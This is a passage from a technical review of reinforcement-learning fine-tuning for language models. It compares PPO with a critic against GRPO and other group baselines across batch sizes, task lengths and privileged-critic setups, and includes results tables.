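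c/√(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but can't raise the cosine above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 256 responses, the cosines are 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 65,536, they are 0.79 and 0.97. The curves cross at

B* = (c²_PPO ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO ν_PPO)/(c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

which is about 4,300 here. PPO's bias comes from relying on the critic's later predictions. With little bootstrapping, the two alignments are close, and GRPO may catch up without ever overtaking.

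Longer responses tend to make the gradient estimate noisier. Without a baseline, the gradient from one response is its reward times the sum of ∇log π over its H tokens. Each term averages zero given the text before it, so the cross terms also average zero when the sum is squared. If the expected squared norm of each term is at most C and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the gradient's variance is at most CH, a bound that grows with length because a single reward is used to train more tokens.

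The experiments covered two simulated control tasks (swinging up a pendulum and making a cheetah-like figure run), single-turn mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, and terminal-agent tasks of up to 64 turns with a 4-billion-parameter model. A program computed every reward, and the experiments used no KL penalty. PPO's critic learned from Monte Carlo targets. The policy used the length-adaptive λ with α at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, which gave the final reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51, respectively, at the first token of a long response.

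The next table gives the batch size from which GRPO led or tied at every larger size tested. A lead means a difference of more than two standard errors.

| Setting | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
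| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| Cheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| Cheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| Cheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
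| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

GRPO usually needed larger batches when episodes were longer, and it overtook PPO mainly where PPO relied heavily on the critic. Gradient measurements on the control tasks support the explanation. For the cheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 in 5-action episodes to 4,032 in 200-action episodes. PPO's gradients were always less aligned than GRPO's, but they were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic improved neither alignment nor noise.

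The scores for the language models show how much was at stake. They are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
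| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On mathematics, the critic's advantage shrank from almost 3 points to nothing as the batch grew. Each mathematics score averages three training seeds, but each terminal score comes from one run, and its standard error covers only the variation between repeated evaluations of that run. PPO's leads of 3 to 6 points on the terminal tasks at the two smaller batch sizes could therefore be partly due to luck in training. Luck is less likely because both PPO settings led at both sizes, though all the PPO runs started from the same pretrained critic.

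A critic can also save computation when responses take a lot of computation to generate. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses scored about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, but even with those included, PPO used less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. At 2,048 responses, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

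Light bootstrapping seems to be the safest setting for the policy when there is a critic. With it, PPO matched GRPO on the language-model tasks even with the largest batches. Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, but lowering the policy's λ to 0.999888 noticeably raised the reward on the reasoning puzzles. At that value, the final reward still has a weight of about 40% at the first of 8,192 tokens.

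### Giving the critic hidden information

The PPO critics in Wei and colleagues' comparison received information that ordinary critics lack. Their input included the reference answer and a solution for each mathematics problem, and the grading tests and target state for each terminal task. The policy received none of this. Such a privileged critic can use information that will be unavailable after training because the finished model doesn't need the critic.

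At λ = 1, giving the critic information z that is hidden from the policy leaves the policy gradient unbiased if z is independent of the next token given the text so far. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, as do the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but the rest of the response being scored and its own reward do not. With unlimited training, extra information can only lower the critic's expected squared error. The prompt already determines the reference answer, so supplying it doesn't change the true value, but it helps in practice because the critic no longer has to solve the problem itself.

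Venkatraman and colleagues tested privileged critics in four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. The privileged critic had the highest explained variance and led to the highest reward in all four. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic received the completed grid. On the program-prediction task it received only the three other responses and their rewards, and it still beat both the group average and an ordinary critic. This version is the easiest to use elsewhere because it needs no reference answer.

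Qi and colleagues found that a privileged critic can also speed up overfitting. On 1,460 problems, showing the critic the reference answer made the training reward rise faster, but the AIME 2025 score peaked earlier and then fell. On about 40,000 problems, showing it the reference answer improved both. Showing it official solutions gave a modest gain, even though only about 7,300 of the problems had one.

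In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, giving the critic hidden information raised its explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97, but changed the policy's average test accuracy by at most 0.3 points. One likely reason is that the two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, where the policy's choices can still change the outcome most. The similar test accuracy also suggests that hidden information doesn't explain PPO's results on mathematics. The researchers report no such comparison for the terminal agents, whose critics saw the grading tests.

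### Evidence closer to preference rewards

Qi and colleagues compared BPCO, their recipe with a bounded critic, with a group baseline that samples 16 responses per prompt. On the 40,000 mathematics problems, BPCO beat the baseline with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another problem set, it beat the baseline with one 30-billion-parameter model and roughly matched it with another. All methods used the same total number of responses, but BPCO samples only one per prompt, so its batches covered 16 times as many prompts. This may account for part of its advantage. The comparisons also exclude the memory and computation that the critic needs.

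The BPCO experiment with open-ended prompts, in which a language model judged responses against rubrics, is closer to RLHF. BPCO learned faster than the group baseline, but the baseline eventually reached about the same reward. When the critic was shown the rubric, its explained variance rose, but the policy did not improve. The same judge supplied the training reward and measured the outcome, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer the responses.

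A rubric score also has a known range and means roughly the same thing for every prompt. A preference reward model's scores have an offset that varies by prompt, which should favour group baselines in RLHF. Short responses should also favour group baselines, if the pattern in Wei and colleagues' experiments holds for learned rewards.

In direct comparisons using learned preference rewards, methods without a critic mostly did better. *Back to Basics* found that RLOO outperformed PPO, and P3O also did better than PPO on assistant dialogues, but GRPO collapsed sooner than PPO in the phone-call experiments by Zhu and colleagues. All three comparisons predate BPCO, so they tested only older critics, and none varied the batch size to find the point at which a critic is no longer worth using.

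RLHF could also use a privileged critic, which takes as input the other responses to a prompt and their scores. The critic could estimate the prompt's offset immediately from those scores and still track how the current response was developing. TETHER uses the same scores in a simpler way. Venkatraman and colleagues tested both ideas only with verifiable rewards.
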